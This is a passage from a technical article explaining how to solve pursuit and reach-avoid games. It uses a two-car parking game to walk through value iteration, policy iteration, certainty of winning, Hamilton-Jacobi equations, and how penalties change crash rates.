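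One might expect the new intervals to need cutting in turn. They don't, because a half-unit move takes each interval exactly onto its neighbour, unless a wall keeps the car where it is. The vertical axis works the same way, so each car has 8 × 8 = 64 small squares. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares for each chosen spot, and 8,192 regions in all. (This ignores cars that sit exactly on the left or bottom wall.)

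A car can reach 64 positions from its starting point, one in each small square. The infinite game therefore consists of copies of a finite game with 8,192 states, one copy for each way of placing the two cars inside their squares.

In other games of this class, the algorithm may never finish. If a car rolls down a slope so that its distance from a wall doubles at each step, and a cell edge lies one unit from the wall, the algorithm has to cut at ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on, because a car that starts closer to the wall takes longer to cross the edge and so has a different value. Yan and colleagues prove that every guess their algorithm produces needs only finitely many regions, but they note that the true value may need infinitely many.

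### What happens in each round

The algorithm begins with the pairs of cells and a value of 0 everywhere. Each round then has three steps:

1. Cut the cells so that, for every pair of moves, all positions in a piece lead to the same region of the previous round.
2. Pick one position in each piece, solve its matrix game by linear programming, and give the result to the whole piece.
3. Compare the new values with the old ones, and stop if the change is below a chosen tolerance.

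After the first round, the value of each region is its immediate reward. Each later round extends the value of parking to positions one move farther away. For example, if a parker is one move from its chosen cell and the blocker is too far away to interfere, its value is 0 after the first round, then 600, 960 and 1,176 after the next three. A parker two moves away first has a positive value, 360, after the third round.

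Each linear program is tiny, with only five or six unknowns, because the parker has at most five actions.

One region where the answer involves chance is easy to work out by hand. Spot A is in cell (3, 4), as in the earlier example. The parker, heading for A, is at (1.7, 2.7), in the upper right quarter of cell (2, 3). The blocker is already in A's cell, at (2.2, 3.2). The parker needs two moves to get in, either up and then right or right and then up. The blocker can move left out of the cell and crash into a parker that went up, or move down and crash into one that went right.

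If the parker gets past without a crash, it reaches A's cell one move later, and the blocker can be there too. That is worth 1,250 on arrival, or 0.6 × 1,250 = 750 one move earlier. If they crash on the way, the parker also loses 1,000, which leaves 750 − 1,000 = −250. Multiplying both values by 0.6 again gives the entries for the current position.

| | Blocker goes left | Blocker goes down | Blocker stays in A's cell |
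|---|---|---|---|
| Parker goes up | −150 | 450 | 450 |
| Parker goes right | 450 | −150 | 450 |

If the parker always goes up, the blocker can hold it to −150. If it goes up or right with equal probability, it averages at least 150. It might do better by also using its other two moves, which take it away from A, but the value can't exceed 450 because the blocker can hold it to that by staying in A's cell.

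In the lower left quarter of the same cell, the parker couldn't leave by going up or right, so it wouldn't risk a crash on this move. The percept is the same in both quarters, which can be distinguished only by the finer regions.

### When a neural network draws the cells

The method also works when a trained network determines which cell a car is in, provided the network is built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

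The parking game's network has ten of these units, which take a car's two coordinates as input. Each unit switches between zero and positive output along a straight line across the lot, and ten lines cut a square into at most 56 pieces. Inside each piece, every unit's output is either 0 or a weighted sum, so the network's score for each grid cell is a linear formula in the coordinates. Two scores are equal along a straight line within a piece, so the border between two learned cells is made of straight segments.

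Straight edges let a computer store a region exactly, as a list of linear inequalities. The algorithm joins two regions' lists to find where they overlap, and shifts the constants in a region's inequalities to find the positions from which a move leads into it. A linear program then checks whether any position satisfies the whole list.

Learned borders don't run along half-unit lines, so shifting them produces new cuts that the algorithm has to shift again in the next round. The cutting still ends in the parking game, because the lot has room for at most 15 horizontal and 15 vertical shifts by multiples of half a unit. But the number of regions could be far larger than 8,192.

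Yan and colleagues compute the network's cells exactly, but they instead solve the game with the version that rounds coordinates up, which they call a linear regression model. Their run therefore shows that the algorithm works on a small game with convenient cells, but not how long it would take to solve a game with real neural perception.

### The run and its accuracy

The program is a Python prototype that solves the linear programs with SciPy, a standard scientific computing library. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, it stopped after 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds, a little over an hour. For each chosen spot, the final regions were the product of two 8 × 8 grids, as expected from the half-unit argument.

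If the program solved one linear program per region in every round, it solved about 377,000 of them, at roughly ten milliseconds each. That is slow for problems with about six unknowns, so the hour-long running time is probably due more to the prototype than to the difficulty of the game.

The method takes four more rounds than expected. The largest change is 1,000 in the first round and shrinks by at least 40% in each later one, so it should fall below 10⁻⁶ by round 42. Small errors in the linear programs or a different way of measuring the change could explain the extra rounds, but the paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

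Yan and colleagues warn that stopping when two successive guesses nearly agree does not guarantee a solution within the tolerance. Discounting limits the error, though. If the last change was at most *d* everywhere, all future changes add up to at most 0.6*d* + 0.36*d* + … = 1.5*d*. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025) prove a similar bound for strategies in finite games in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*. If one more round would change the values by at most *d*, and both players take their strategies from the current values, neither can gain more than 2 × 0.6/(1 − 0.6) × *d* = 3*d* by switching to another strategy.

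In the parking game, the bound would be about 0.000003, while payoffs run to 2,500. The bound assumes that the program compared the guesses in every region and solved the matrix games exactly. Yan and colleagues suggest comparing guesses at a finite set of points, which is enough only if the set includes a point from each region.

The warning matters much more in games without discounting. Suppose a car has a one in ten million chance of reaching its goal at each step and can keep trying forever. It is certain to succeed eventually, so the true value is 1. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0, which rises by about one ten-millionth per round. With a tolerance of one millionth, it stops after the first round and reports a value of almost 0.

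*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) gives the first valid stopping rule for finite games of this kind with simultaneous moves. Two earlier proposals were wrong. The algorithm computes a second sequence of guesses that starts too high and comes down, and it stops when the upper and lower guesses are close. The hard part was getting the upper guesses to come down, because if the players can circle through the same states forever, each state's high guess can keep the others high.

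### What the computed parker does

The published plots show the parker's value and strategy across the lot, with the blocker's position and the chosen spot held fixed. The shade of each arrow shows the probability that the parker moves in that direction.

Because of discounting, the value rises as the parker gets closer to its chosen spot. The blocker's entire cell also stands out, because a parker that starts anywhere in it has already crashed.

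Some of the moves are counterintuitive. In the small square between 1.0 and 1.5 across and between 3.5 and 4.0 up, near the top left, the parker drives left, away from its chosen spot. An earlier version of *Strategy synthesis for zero-sum neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic games* explains that the parker can't avoid a crash on the way to the spot, so it is better to crash later. If the parker is sure to be hit on the next move, delaying the crash by one move reduces the discounted penalty from 600 to 360.

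The 2024 text reports the same run but explains the move differently. According to this explanation, the parker avoids a crash by keeping away, because the blocker is closer to the spot. The text adds that the chosen spot changes with probability 0.5 at each step, so the parker will probably be able to park before the blocker arrives. This point doesn't fit the game's rule, which redraws the spot only when both cars are approaching it. A parker driving away from its spot can't trigger a redraw with that move, though it may get one later.

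The two texts also disagree about whether the parker is certain to crash, but retreating makes sense either way, because it delays a crash and, if the crash isn't certain, may prevent it. The sign of the value in that square could help settle the disagreement. A negative value would mean that the blocker can force a crash at least some of the time, because a parker that can avoid every crash can keep driving around and so never has a value below 0.

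The earlier text describes another strange move. In the square between 1.5 and 2.0 across and between 0.5 and 1.0 up, the parker goes right to meet the conditions for a redraw. When a pair of moves triggers a redraw, its entry in the matrix game is based on the next position's average value over the two spots. Suppose that position is worth −200 if the parker is still heading for the guarded spot and 600 if it has switched to the other one. The average is 200, so the entry is 0.6 × 200 = 120. Without the redraw, it would be 0.6 × (−200) = −120.

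The blocker can prevent the redraw by not approaching the spot. Moving right is therefore worthwhile only if the blocker is likely enough to approach, or if holding back would be about as bad for the blocker as the redraw.

### Policy iteration

Value iteration repeatedly improves an estimate of the values and derives the strategies from it at the end. *Policy iteration* keeps a strategy for each side, calculates the values that result from these strategies, and uses them to improve the strategies. With a single agent, policy iteration usually takes fewer rounds, because evaluating a strategy accounts for all future steps at once, while each round of value iteration adds only one more step.

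This is harder with two opponents. Hoffman and Karp's 1966 method fixes one player's strategy and computes the other's best reply, which means solving a complete one-player problem in every round. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's 1969 method holds both strategies fixed while evaluating them. This takes much less computation, but it can cycle forever because each player improves against an opponent that is changing at the same time.

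Yan and colleagues adapt a 2021 method by Dimitri Bertsekas that avoids both problems, and extend it from finitely many states to continuous positions. The parker chooses the probabilities of its moves, and the blocker responds to those probabilities but not to the move the parker then draws. This separates the two sides' decisions, so the algorithm never has to solve a matrix game. Its four operations are evaluating and improving each side's strategy. They can run in any order, as long as each one keeps being repeated.

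The algorithm stores two estimates for each side, one from the latest evaluation and one from the latest improvement. Each side plans with whichever estimate of the other is less favourable to itself, so an outdated, overly hopeful estimate can't make the algorithm cycle.

The proof of convergence splits the discount factor between the two sides using a constant γ, which must be greater than 1 and less than 1/0.6. If all four operations run together, each round multiplies the error by at most the larger of 1/γ and 0.6γ. This bound is lowest at γ ≈ 1.29, where it is about 0.775. Over two rounds, the bound is 0.6, the same as for one round of value iteration, so the guarantee is no stronger. Any gain over value iteration has to come from rounds that need less computation, or from convergence that is faster in practice than the bound guarantees.

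Dropping the matrix games complicates the algorithm. Since the blocker's reply depends on the parker's probabilities, the algorithm has to divide both the lot and the set of possible probabilities, and it has to divide the lot several times per round. Yan and colleagues describe the method as harder to implement, and their parking run uses only value iteration. They expect policy iteration to need less computation and run faster, but they have no timings for this game to support that.

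### Newer methods and larger games

Once the 8,192 regions are known, the parking game is an ordinary finite game, so solvers for finite games can solve it. These solvers have improved since 2024. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method can run forever, and Badger and colleagues show that Filar and Tolwinski's well-known 1991 repair of it can too. The counterexample has three states, only one of which offers any choice, and happens to use the parking game's discount factor of 0.6.

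Their own algorithm makes the same fast jump as policy iteration, then checks how far the resulting values are from satisfying *V* = *TV*. If the jump hasn't helped enough, the algorithm either corrects it with value iteration steps or discards it and takes a single value iteration step instead. The algorithm is hard to beat on random-looking benchmark games. In a set that includes games of 200 to 1,000 states, its median time was 2.3 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for value iteration.

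The parking game would probably benefit less. Those tests used discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and value iteration gets much slower as the factor approaches 1. Reducing the error a millionfold takes up to about 28 rounds at the parking game's factor of 0.6, and up to about 13,800 at 0.999. The choice of algorithm would matter far more if the parker cared about the distant future.

*Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) presents another way to stop the cycling. The method evaluates both current strategies and then solves one matrix game per state, with a small penalty for strategies far from a fixed reference mix. Without the penalty, a tiny change in one entry of the matrix can make the best strategy jump. The penalty makes the strategy change gradually, and it shrinks from round to round so that the final answer is correct. Li proves that the method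 converges even though it never solves a one-player problem, but unlike Bertsekas's approach, it still has to solve the matrix games.

None of this removes the main obstacle to larger games, which is that each added car multiplies the number of states. With 64 squares per car and one chosen spot, two cars have 4,096 joint positions, three have about 262,000 and four have nearly 17 million. *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (2026) studies pursuit between teams, with discounting and full observation as in the car park. It combines value iteration done in advance with a search through possible continuations during play.

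A good implementation can handle much larger grids than the parking prototype did. In *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (2025), a solver took three hours to solve a game between an attacking and a defending drone on a six-dimensional grid of about 819 million points. That grid had 100,000 times as many points as the parking prototype had regions, yet solving it took less than three times as long. The comparison somewhat overstates the drone solver's advantage, since its grid only approximates the values between points, while the parking regions are exact.

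Grids of any kind fail when there are many vehicles. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) considers a game with 14 pursuers and one evader, whose state takes 45 numbers to describe. Dividing the range of each number into eight intervals would give about 4 × 10⁴⁰ regions. The method uses random samples instead and needs about 7 megabytes of memory per iteration. Its reported errors in the governing equation are below 0.01, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee the strategies at every position.

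Another way to limit the number of regions is to stop cutting them. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) keeps its regions and computes two sets for each move, one that overestimates which regions the move might lead to and one that underestimates them. A parker in column 1 that moves right would be recorded as ending up in column 1 or 2. The results are less precise, but the approach can handle a random disturbance that spreads a car's next position over a continuous range. Yan and colleagues' method can't, because it allows each move only finitely many outcomes.

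## When is one side certain to win?

The value of a position is an average, so we can't always tell from it how often the parker crashes. A value of 200 might come from a safe but slow trip, or from a gamble that often ends in a collision. We can instead drop the rewards and ask whether the parker can reach a spot without a crash, whatever the blocker does. In this version, called a *reach-avoid game*, the parker wins if it gets to a spot before any crash, however long that takes, and loses if it crashes first or drives around forever.

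The new question can change which side a position favors. In the example worked out by hand earlier, the blocker was already in the chosen spot's cell and the parker was two moves away. That position is worth at least 150 to the parker, because it can drive in beside the blocker and collect half the reward. If every crash counts as a failure, however, the parker cannot win from there, because the blocker can park in the cell and stay there forever. This also keeps the parker from switching to the other spot.

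### Three kinds of certainty

With simultaneous moves, certainty comes in degrees. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, distinguish three:

- The parker wins *surely* if it has a strategy that reaches a spot in every possible course of play.
- It wins *almost surely* if it has a strategy that reaches a spot with probability 1.
- It wins *limit-surely* if, for every number *e* above 0, it has a strategy that succeeds with probability at least 1 − *e*.

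A parker is certain to win if it is one move from its spot and the blocker is on the far side of the lot, because it can simply drive in.

The parker has an almost-sure win, but not a sure one, in the two-spot game where it can turn back from a guarded spot without crashing and try again. If it tosses a fair coin to choose a spot each time, it gets in with probability one half per round, whatever the blocker does. The chance that it is still outside after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that it stays outside forever is 0. The win isn't sure because the blocker could, by luck, guess right every time.

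The three kinds of win also differ in how long the parker may have to wait. If the parker can win surely, it can do so in at most as many moves as there are states. An almost-sure win has no such bound, but the average number of moves is finite. If the parker can win only limit-surely, even the average has no upper bound that holds against every blocker.

The surely winning states are easy to find. The computer starts with the states where the parker has already arrived safely. It then adds every state in which the parker has a move that leads into the set whatever the blocker does, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The running time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the game. For the other two kinds of winning state, de Alfaro and colleagues give algorithms whose running time grows with the square of that number. All these algorithms use only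 whether each outcome is impossible, possible or certain, not its exact probability. An engineer could therefore use them with a model that records that a car can skid but not how often it does.

### A blocker with one lunge

The game *hide-or-run* shows how a parker can win limit-surely but not almost surely. In the original, one player hides behind a hill and wants to get home, and the other has one snowball. In the car-park version, the parker waits behind a pillar and the blocker can lunge across the lane once, after which it is stuck. In each round, the parker stays or runs while the blocker waits or lunges.

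| | Blocker waits | Blocker lunges |
|---|---|---|
| Parker runs | Parker reaches the spot | Crash |
| Parker stays | Same position again | Parker is safe and can drive to the spot |

Suppose the parker runs with a small probability *e* in every round. If the blocker waits *n* rounds and then lunges, the two crash only if the parker stays for those *n* rounds and runs in the next. This has probability *e*(1 − *e*)^*n*, which is at most *e*. If the blocker never lunges, the parker eventually runs and gets home. The parker therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − *e* against every blocker.

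The blocker can't improve on an immediate lunge by randomizing when it lunges. In *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024) work out the case where it lunges with probability *x* in each round. The chance of a crash is then *xe*/(*e* + *x*(1 − *e*)). With *e* and *x* both at 1%, this is about 0.5%, compared with 1% for an immediate lunge.

The parker can make *e* as small as it likes, so the value of this game is 1, but no strategy achieves 1. A parker that never runs while the blocker can still lunge will wait forever if the blocker does too. Any other parker has a first round in which it runs with positive probability, and a blocker that lunges in that round causes a crash with that probability. Since there is no best strategy, the parker's designers have to decide how much risk to accept, and a smaller risk means a longer wait. Against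 a blocker that never lunges, the parker waits 100 rounds on average at *e* = 1% and 10,000 at 0.01%.

If the blocker lunges with the same positive probability in every round, the parker can wait for the lunge, which is certain to come eventually, and then drive home. If the blocker never lunges, the parker can run at once. So any blocker that ignores the round number loses with probability 1 to a parker that knows its strategy. A blocker that counts rounds can do better, for example by lunging with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. The chance that it never lunges is then better than even, so a parker that waits for a lunge may wait forever, but running in any given round is also risky because the blocker may lunge then. No parker can succeed with probability 1 against this strategy. Neither driver needed memory in the discounted game, but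 here the blocker needs an ever-growing count of rounds to avoid certain defeat.

Hide-or-run also depends on the moves being simultaneous. If the blocker had to commit first in each round, the parker could run as soon as it saw the blocker wait, and would be certain to win. If the parker had to commit first, the blocker would lunge whenever it ran and wait whenever it stayed, so the parker would never get home. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that in any game with turns and no chance events, one side can be certain of winning without randomising.

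Values below 1 can also be impossible to achieve exactly. Grobelna and colleagues describe a version in which running is dangerous even if the opponent waits. The runner then gets home, stays put or falls, each with probability one third. The value drops to one half, and the runner can get as close to it as it likes but never achieve it.

### What a deadline costs

If the parker has *n* rounds in which to run, and also counts as home if the blocker has wasted its lunge by the end of them, the parker has *n* + 1 plans. It can run in any one of the *n* rounds or not run at all. Suppose it secretly picks one of these plans with equal probability. Whatever the blocker does, exactly one plan fails. The blocker can choose when to lunge in the same way, so neither side can do better, and the value is *n*/(*n* + 1). This is 1/2 with one round, 2/3 with two and 0.99 with 99.

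These are also the successive estimates that value iteration produces for the game without a deadline. They approach 1 so slowly that, with the parking program's tolerance of 10⁻⁶, value iteration would stop after about 1,000 rounds with an error of about 0.001.

Winning several such games in a row can take far longer. In *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen imagine Dante climbing the seven terraces of Purgatory. Each day Lucifer hides a penny and Dante guesses which side is up. A correct guess takes him up one terrace. If he wrongly guesses heads, he goes back to the bottom, and if he wrongly guesses tails, he is lost forever. The game's value is 1, so Dante can make his chance of reaching Paradise as close to 1 as he likes, though never exactly 1. But any strategy that guarantees him even a 3/4 chance allows Lucifer to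 keep him in Purgatory for about 10²⁵ years.

The usual algorithms can therefore be very slow. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010), in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, ran a form of policy iteration on Dante's game, and after 100 million rounds its estimate of the value had reached 0.248. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger had already proved that value iteration never does better than this method after the same number of rounds. Hansen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, both methods need a number of rounds that is doubly exponential in the number of positions, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. 46 rounds were enough for the parking game only because its rewards shrink so fast.

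### How impatience changes the play

Discounting works like a soft deadline. Suppose getting home in hide-or-run is worth 1, a crash is worth 0, and the discount factor is *b*. If the blocker lunges while the parker stays, the parker gets home one round later and receives *b*. If both do nothing, they play the same game one round later, which is worth *b* times the game's value *v*.

Let *p* be the probability that the parker runs. Its expected payoff is *b*(1 − *p*) if the blocker lunges and *p* + *bv*(1 − *p*) if the blocker waits. At the best *p*, both equal *v*. The payoff against a lunge gives 1 − *p* = *v*/*b*, and putting this into the payoff against waiting gives *v* = 1 − *v*/*b* + *v*², or

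*bv*² − (1 + *b*)*v* + *b* = 0.

The two solutions multiply to 1, so only one of them is below 1, and that one is the value. The blocker's best strategy is to lunge with probability 1 − *v*, because running then gives the parker *v*.

| Discount factor | Value | Parker runs | Blocker lunges | Chance that play ends in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 25% | 55% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 20% | 28% | 13% |
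| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9% | 10% | 5% |

Discounting gives the parker a best strategy, but that strategy risks a crash. At the parking game's discount factor of 0.6, the parker runs a quarter of the time, and the blocker could cause a crash with probability 25% by lunging at once. The parker could reduce that risk to 1% or less by running less often, but it would lose more from the delay than it gained from the lower risk. When the discount factor *b* is close to 1, the value falls short of 1 by about the square root of 1 − *b*, so a value of 0.99 requires a discount factor of about 0.9999.

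The exact percentages depend on treating a crash as no worse than never arriving. With a penalty for crashing, as in the parking game, the parker would run less often.

### When the cars move continuously

Real cars move smoothly rather than in half-unit jumps. In a *differential game*, both players likewise steer continuously. The theory goes back to the mathematician Rufus Isaacs. In *Matching-Based Capture Strategies for 3D Heterogeneous Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, Yan, Duan and colleagues (2019) trace games about guarding a target to his 1965 book on differential games.

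Isaacs's central idea was the *barrier*, a surface that divides all starting positions into those from which the attacker can reach the target whatever the defender does and those from which the defender can always prevent it. Yan, Shi and Zhong (2019) explain in *Task Assignment for Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games in Convex Domains via Analytical Barriers* that constructing the barrier is the core of solving such a game.

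For simple vehicles, the barrier depends on which car can reach each place first. If the cars are points that have the same top speed, can turn instantly and crash only if they meet, the parker can be first to any place that is nearer to it than to the blocker. These places lie on the parker's side of the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining the two cars.

In one example, the parker starts at (1, 1), the blocker starts at (3, 2), and the parker can take either of two spots, at (1, 3) and (3, 1). The blocker is only 1 unit from the spot at (3, 1), so the parker can't count on that one. But the parker is 2 units from the spot at (1, 3) and the blocker is √5, or about 2.24, units away, so the parker wins by driving straight there. The blocker can't cut it off, because the parker's starting point and the spot are both on the parker's side of the dividing line, and so is the whole route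 between them.

If the blocker starts at (3, 3) instead, it is 2 units from each spot, the same distance as the parker, and the dividing line runs through both spots. The blocker can then mirror the parker across that line, so that when the parker is at (*x*, *y*), the blocker is at (4 − *y*, 4 − *x*). Mirroring keeps the blocker inside the lot and never requires it to move faster than the parker. Whenever the parker reaches the line, the blocker is at the same point, so the parker can't enter either spot without a crash. Feinting toward one spot and turning to the other doesn't help the parker, because the blocker turns at the same time.

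Mirroring works whenever neither spot is nearer to the parker than to the blocker. If the reflection would fall outside the lot, the blocker can go to the nearest point inside, which never requires a higher speed. So with equal speeds, the parker wins if at least one spot is nearer to it than to the blocker, and otherwise the blocker wins.

To win against a parker at (1, 1), the blocker must start within 2 units of both spots. These positions form a lens with its tips at (1, 1) and (3, 3). The lens covers about 2.3 of the lot's 16 square units, so a blocker placed at random wins only about 14% of the time. The mirroring blocker at (3, 3) is at the tip of the lens, so the parker would get through if the blocker started any farther back along the diagonal or saw the parker's movements even slightly late.

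Real cars also have width. If they crash whenever they come within a distance *r* of each other, the parker must be closer to the spot than the blocker by more than *r*. At (3, 2), it has about 0.24 units to spare.

### When one car is slower

If the parker is slower than the blocker, it can beat the blocker only to places inside a circle, called the *Apollonius circle*. The circle's radius is *ad*/(1 − *a*²), where *a* is the parker's speed divided by the blocker's and *d* is the distance between the cars. For example, if the parker is half as fast as the blocker and 2 units away from it, the radius is 4/3, and the circle extends two-thirds of a unit from the parker toward the blocker and 2 units in the opposite direction. If no spot lies inside the circle, the parker can't be certain of reaching one.

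*Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026) restates the resulting test for an attacker trying to cross a straight line. Suppose the line is a kerb at height 0, and the cars are at heights *y*(parker) and *y*(blocker). The lowest point of the circle is at height

(*y*(parker) − *a*² *y*(blocker) − *ad*)/(1 − *a*²),

and the parker wins if this is negative. For example, if both cars are 1 unit from the kerb and 2 units apart, the parker wins if it has more than about 41% of the blocker's speed. A blocker that misjudges the parker's speed may therefore think it has already won or already lost. The paper's subject is attackers who can exploit that uncertainty.

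### The value function and its equation

Circles and dividing lines work only for the simplest vehicles. A more general method computes a number for each position and reads the winner from its sign. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, describe the target and the crash with two functions of the state *x*, which here contains both cars' positions:

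- *l*(*x*) is 0 or less when the parker is in a spot. We can use its distance from the nearest spot, minus a small tolerance.
- *h*(*x*) is positive during a crash. We can use the crash distance minus the current distance between the cars.

Suppose the parker must be in a spot at a deadline *T* without having crashed. The score for a course of play is the larger of the final value of *l* and the highest value *h* reached. The parker succeeds if the score is 0 or less. The value function *V*(*x*, *t*) is the score that results from position *x* at time *t* when the parker tries to minimize it and the blocker tries to maximize it. The parker's winning region is the set of positions where *V* ≤ 0, and the barrier is the edge of that region.

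Let *u* be the parker's steering, *w* the blocker's, and *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) the resulting rate of change of the state. Margellos and Lygeros prove that *V* is the only solution of

max { *h*(*x*) − *V*, ∂*V*/∂*t* + max over *w* of min over *u* of (∂*V*/∂*x*) · *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) } = 0,

with *V* = max{*l*, *h*} at the deadline. This is a form of the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation*. The long expression after the comma is the rate at which *V* changes when both cars steer as well as they can. Usually it is 0, because *V* already accounts for best play. The exception is when *V* equals *h*, which means that the most dangerous moment is happening now and the score will depend on it.

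Like *V* = *TV* in the game with steps, the equation relates the value of a position to the values just after it, and a computer can solve both by working backward. But here time is continuous, nothing is discounted, and the score depends on the worst moment instead of the sum of rewards. The solution can have creases where the slope ∂*V*/∂*x* doesn't exist, for instance where the parker's best choice jumps from one spot to the other. Mathematicians handle these with a generalised solution called a *viscosity solution*.

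Under this version of the rules, a parker that reaches its spot early can still lose if the blocker hits it there before the deadline. To let the parker win as soon as it arrives, Margellos and Lygeros give it an extra control that can slow or stop both cars. A parker that stops both cars once it is in its spot stays there safely until the deadline. They apply the method to two aircraft that must pass through assigned windows of space and time without a conflict, treating the wind as the opponent. Engineers also use functions like *V* as safety filters, which override a driver that is about to leave the safe region.

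### Why neither car needs to randomise

In the mirroring example, both cars can announce their strategies without helping the other side. The parker facing a blocker at (3, 2) can announce that it is going straight to (1, 3), and the blocker at (3, 3) can announce that it will mirror.

In the game with steps, a wrong guess could put the blocker half a unit out of place, which was sometimes enough for the parker to get past. With continuous motion and perfect sight, a car can correct a wrong guess almost immediately, before losing any distance.

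The equation shows the same thing. Each driver's steering moves only their own car, so the product (∂*V*/∂*x*) · *f* is a sum of two parts, one that depends on *u* and one that depends on *w*. Each driver can optimise their own part without knowing the other's choice, so it makes no difference who chooses first. *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* calls this requirement Isaacs's condition. At every instant, the choice of steering has a saddle point, as in the matrix games where both cars could announce their choices in advance.

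Without that condition, it matters which player can see the other's current steering. Margellos and Lygeros give this small advantage to the player trying to reach the target. Yan, Shi and Zhong give it to the defenders, who need it for strategies like mirroring.

Whether one side is certain to win also depends on the model of motion. If the blocker could lunge too quickly for the parker to react, the players would have to guess, as in hide-or-run, even if all other motion were smooth.

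### Cars with momentum

A car that takes time to change speed can't copy another car's every turn. In *Reach-avoid games for players with damped double integrator dynamics*, Lyu, Deng and colleagues (2025) study an attacker and a defender that control their acceleration while drag slows them. The places such a car can reach at a given time still form a disc, but the disc's centre drifts in the direction the car was already moving.

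This complicates the question of who gets somewhere first. For example, a car whose maximum acceleration and drag coefficient are both 1 has a top speed of 1. If it is driving at that speed toward a spot 0.2 units ahead, it passes the spot at time 0.20 under full throttle and at about 0.26 under full braking. It then overshoots and can't get back until about 1.19. A defender that arrives at time 0.5 misses the car's first pass but is early enough to block its return.

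Lyu and colleagues prove that a car using full acceleration in a constant direction can reach any given place at one, two or three different times. They use these times to redraw the region that the attacker can reach before the defender. Their strategies cover starting positions from which the defender wins, so the attacker tries to get as close to the target as it can before the defender catches it. They show that the strategies meet a necessary condition for being optimal, which is weaker than proving that the strategies are optimal.

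In this model, the attacker wins by reaching the target at any speed. Parking also requires stopping there, which is harder for a car with momentum, so even a proof that the attacker wins would not show that it could park. *Pursuit-Evasion Between a Velocity-Constrained Double-Integrator Pursuer and a Single-Integrator Evader* (2025) covers a mixed case, in which only the pursuer has momentum.

### Games with more dimensions

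Momentum also makes the equation harder to solve. Two point cars on a flat lot have four position coordinates, and including their velocities brings the total to eight variables. According to *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs*, solving the equation on a grid is currently feasible for at most six or seven variables, so the parking game with momentum on both sides is too large for this method.

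The paper studies an even larger game, in which one drone tries to intercept another. Fully describing the two drones takes 24 numbers, 12 for each. The simplified model uses only nine, for the defender's position and velocity and the attacker's position. The paper then splits this model into a horizontal game with six numbers and a vertical game with three, both small enough to solve.

To capture the attacker, the defender has to be close to it horizontally and vertically at the same moment, and solving the parts separately doesn't ensure this. If the defender catches up in height first, it must stay level with the attacker until it has caught up horizontally too. The paper adds a tracking method that keeps it level, proves conditions under which capture is still guaranteed, and demonstrates captures in a physics simulator.

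The simplified attacker can change its velocity instantly, which a real drone can't. A defender that can catch this attacker can also catch a less agile one, so the defender's guarantee still holds. The same simplification would be unsafe for guaranteeing a parker's arrival. A designer who wanted that guarantee would instead have to assume the blocker is more agile than it really is.

Geometric methods need no grid when the vehicles can turn instantly. An evader facing several pursuers can be certain of reaching only the places it can reach before any pursuer does, so its safe region is the overlap of its safe regions against each pursuer alone. Yan, Duan and colleagues use this to prove that, in three dimensions, if a team of faster pursuers can guard a region beyond a flat boundary against one evader, at most three of them are needed. Yan, Shi and Zhong derive formulas for the barrier between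 one evader and any group of pursuers in a plane, then assign pursuers to evaders to stop as many evaders as possible. These calculations remain practical with many players, but they don't cover vehicles with momentum, because the dividing lines and circles no longer hold.

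## Does equilibrium play prevent crashes?

Equilibrium play does not by itself prevent crashes. It guarantees the parker an average payoff against any blocker that follows the model's rules, but very different crash rates can produce the same average.

In the position worked out by hand earlier, where the blocker is already in the chosen spot's cell, the parker can guarantee an average of at least 150 by going up or right with equal probability. The blocker can still crash into it half the time by cutting off one of the two routes. Even a parker with a value of 1,250 may be sharing its spot's cell with the blocker forever, because a crash there still earns half the reward.

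### What a bigger penalty does

Designers who want fewer crashes will probably try a larger penalty first. We can see the effect in the two-spot game, where the parker picks the near or the far spot while the blocker guards one of them. Suppose the parker can now also stay out of both spots, for a payoff of 0.

| Penalty for a crash (near, far) | Average payoff from the best gamble | What the parker should do | Crash rate in equilibrium |
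|---|---|---|---|
| None | 375 | Gamble | 47% |
| Halved (500, 300) | 187.5 | Gamble | 49% |
| Original (1,000, 600) | 0 | Gamble or wait | Anything from 0 to 50% |
| Doubled (2,000, 1,200) | −375 | Wait | 0 |

At the original penalties, waiting forever and a gamble that crashes half the time have the same value. A program that solves the game could return either one, and someone who looked only at the value could not tell which.

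When the penalty is below its original level, raising it makes crashes slightly more common. The parker's best gamble is always to go near 37.5% of the time and far 62.5% of the time, because the penalties at the two spots rise in proportion. But a larger penalty at the near spot helps keep the parker away, so the blocker can guard that spot less and the far one more. Because the parker chooses the far spot more often than the near one, this shift means the blocker catches it more often overall.

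With penalties above their original level, the parker stops moving altogether and the crash rate falls from 50% to 0. No penalty reliably produces a rate in between. At the original penalties, a parker that gambled one time in ten would crash 5% of the time, but it would score no better than one that gambled every time, so the payoff would not keep it at that rate.

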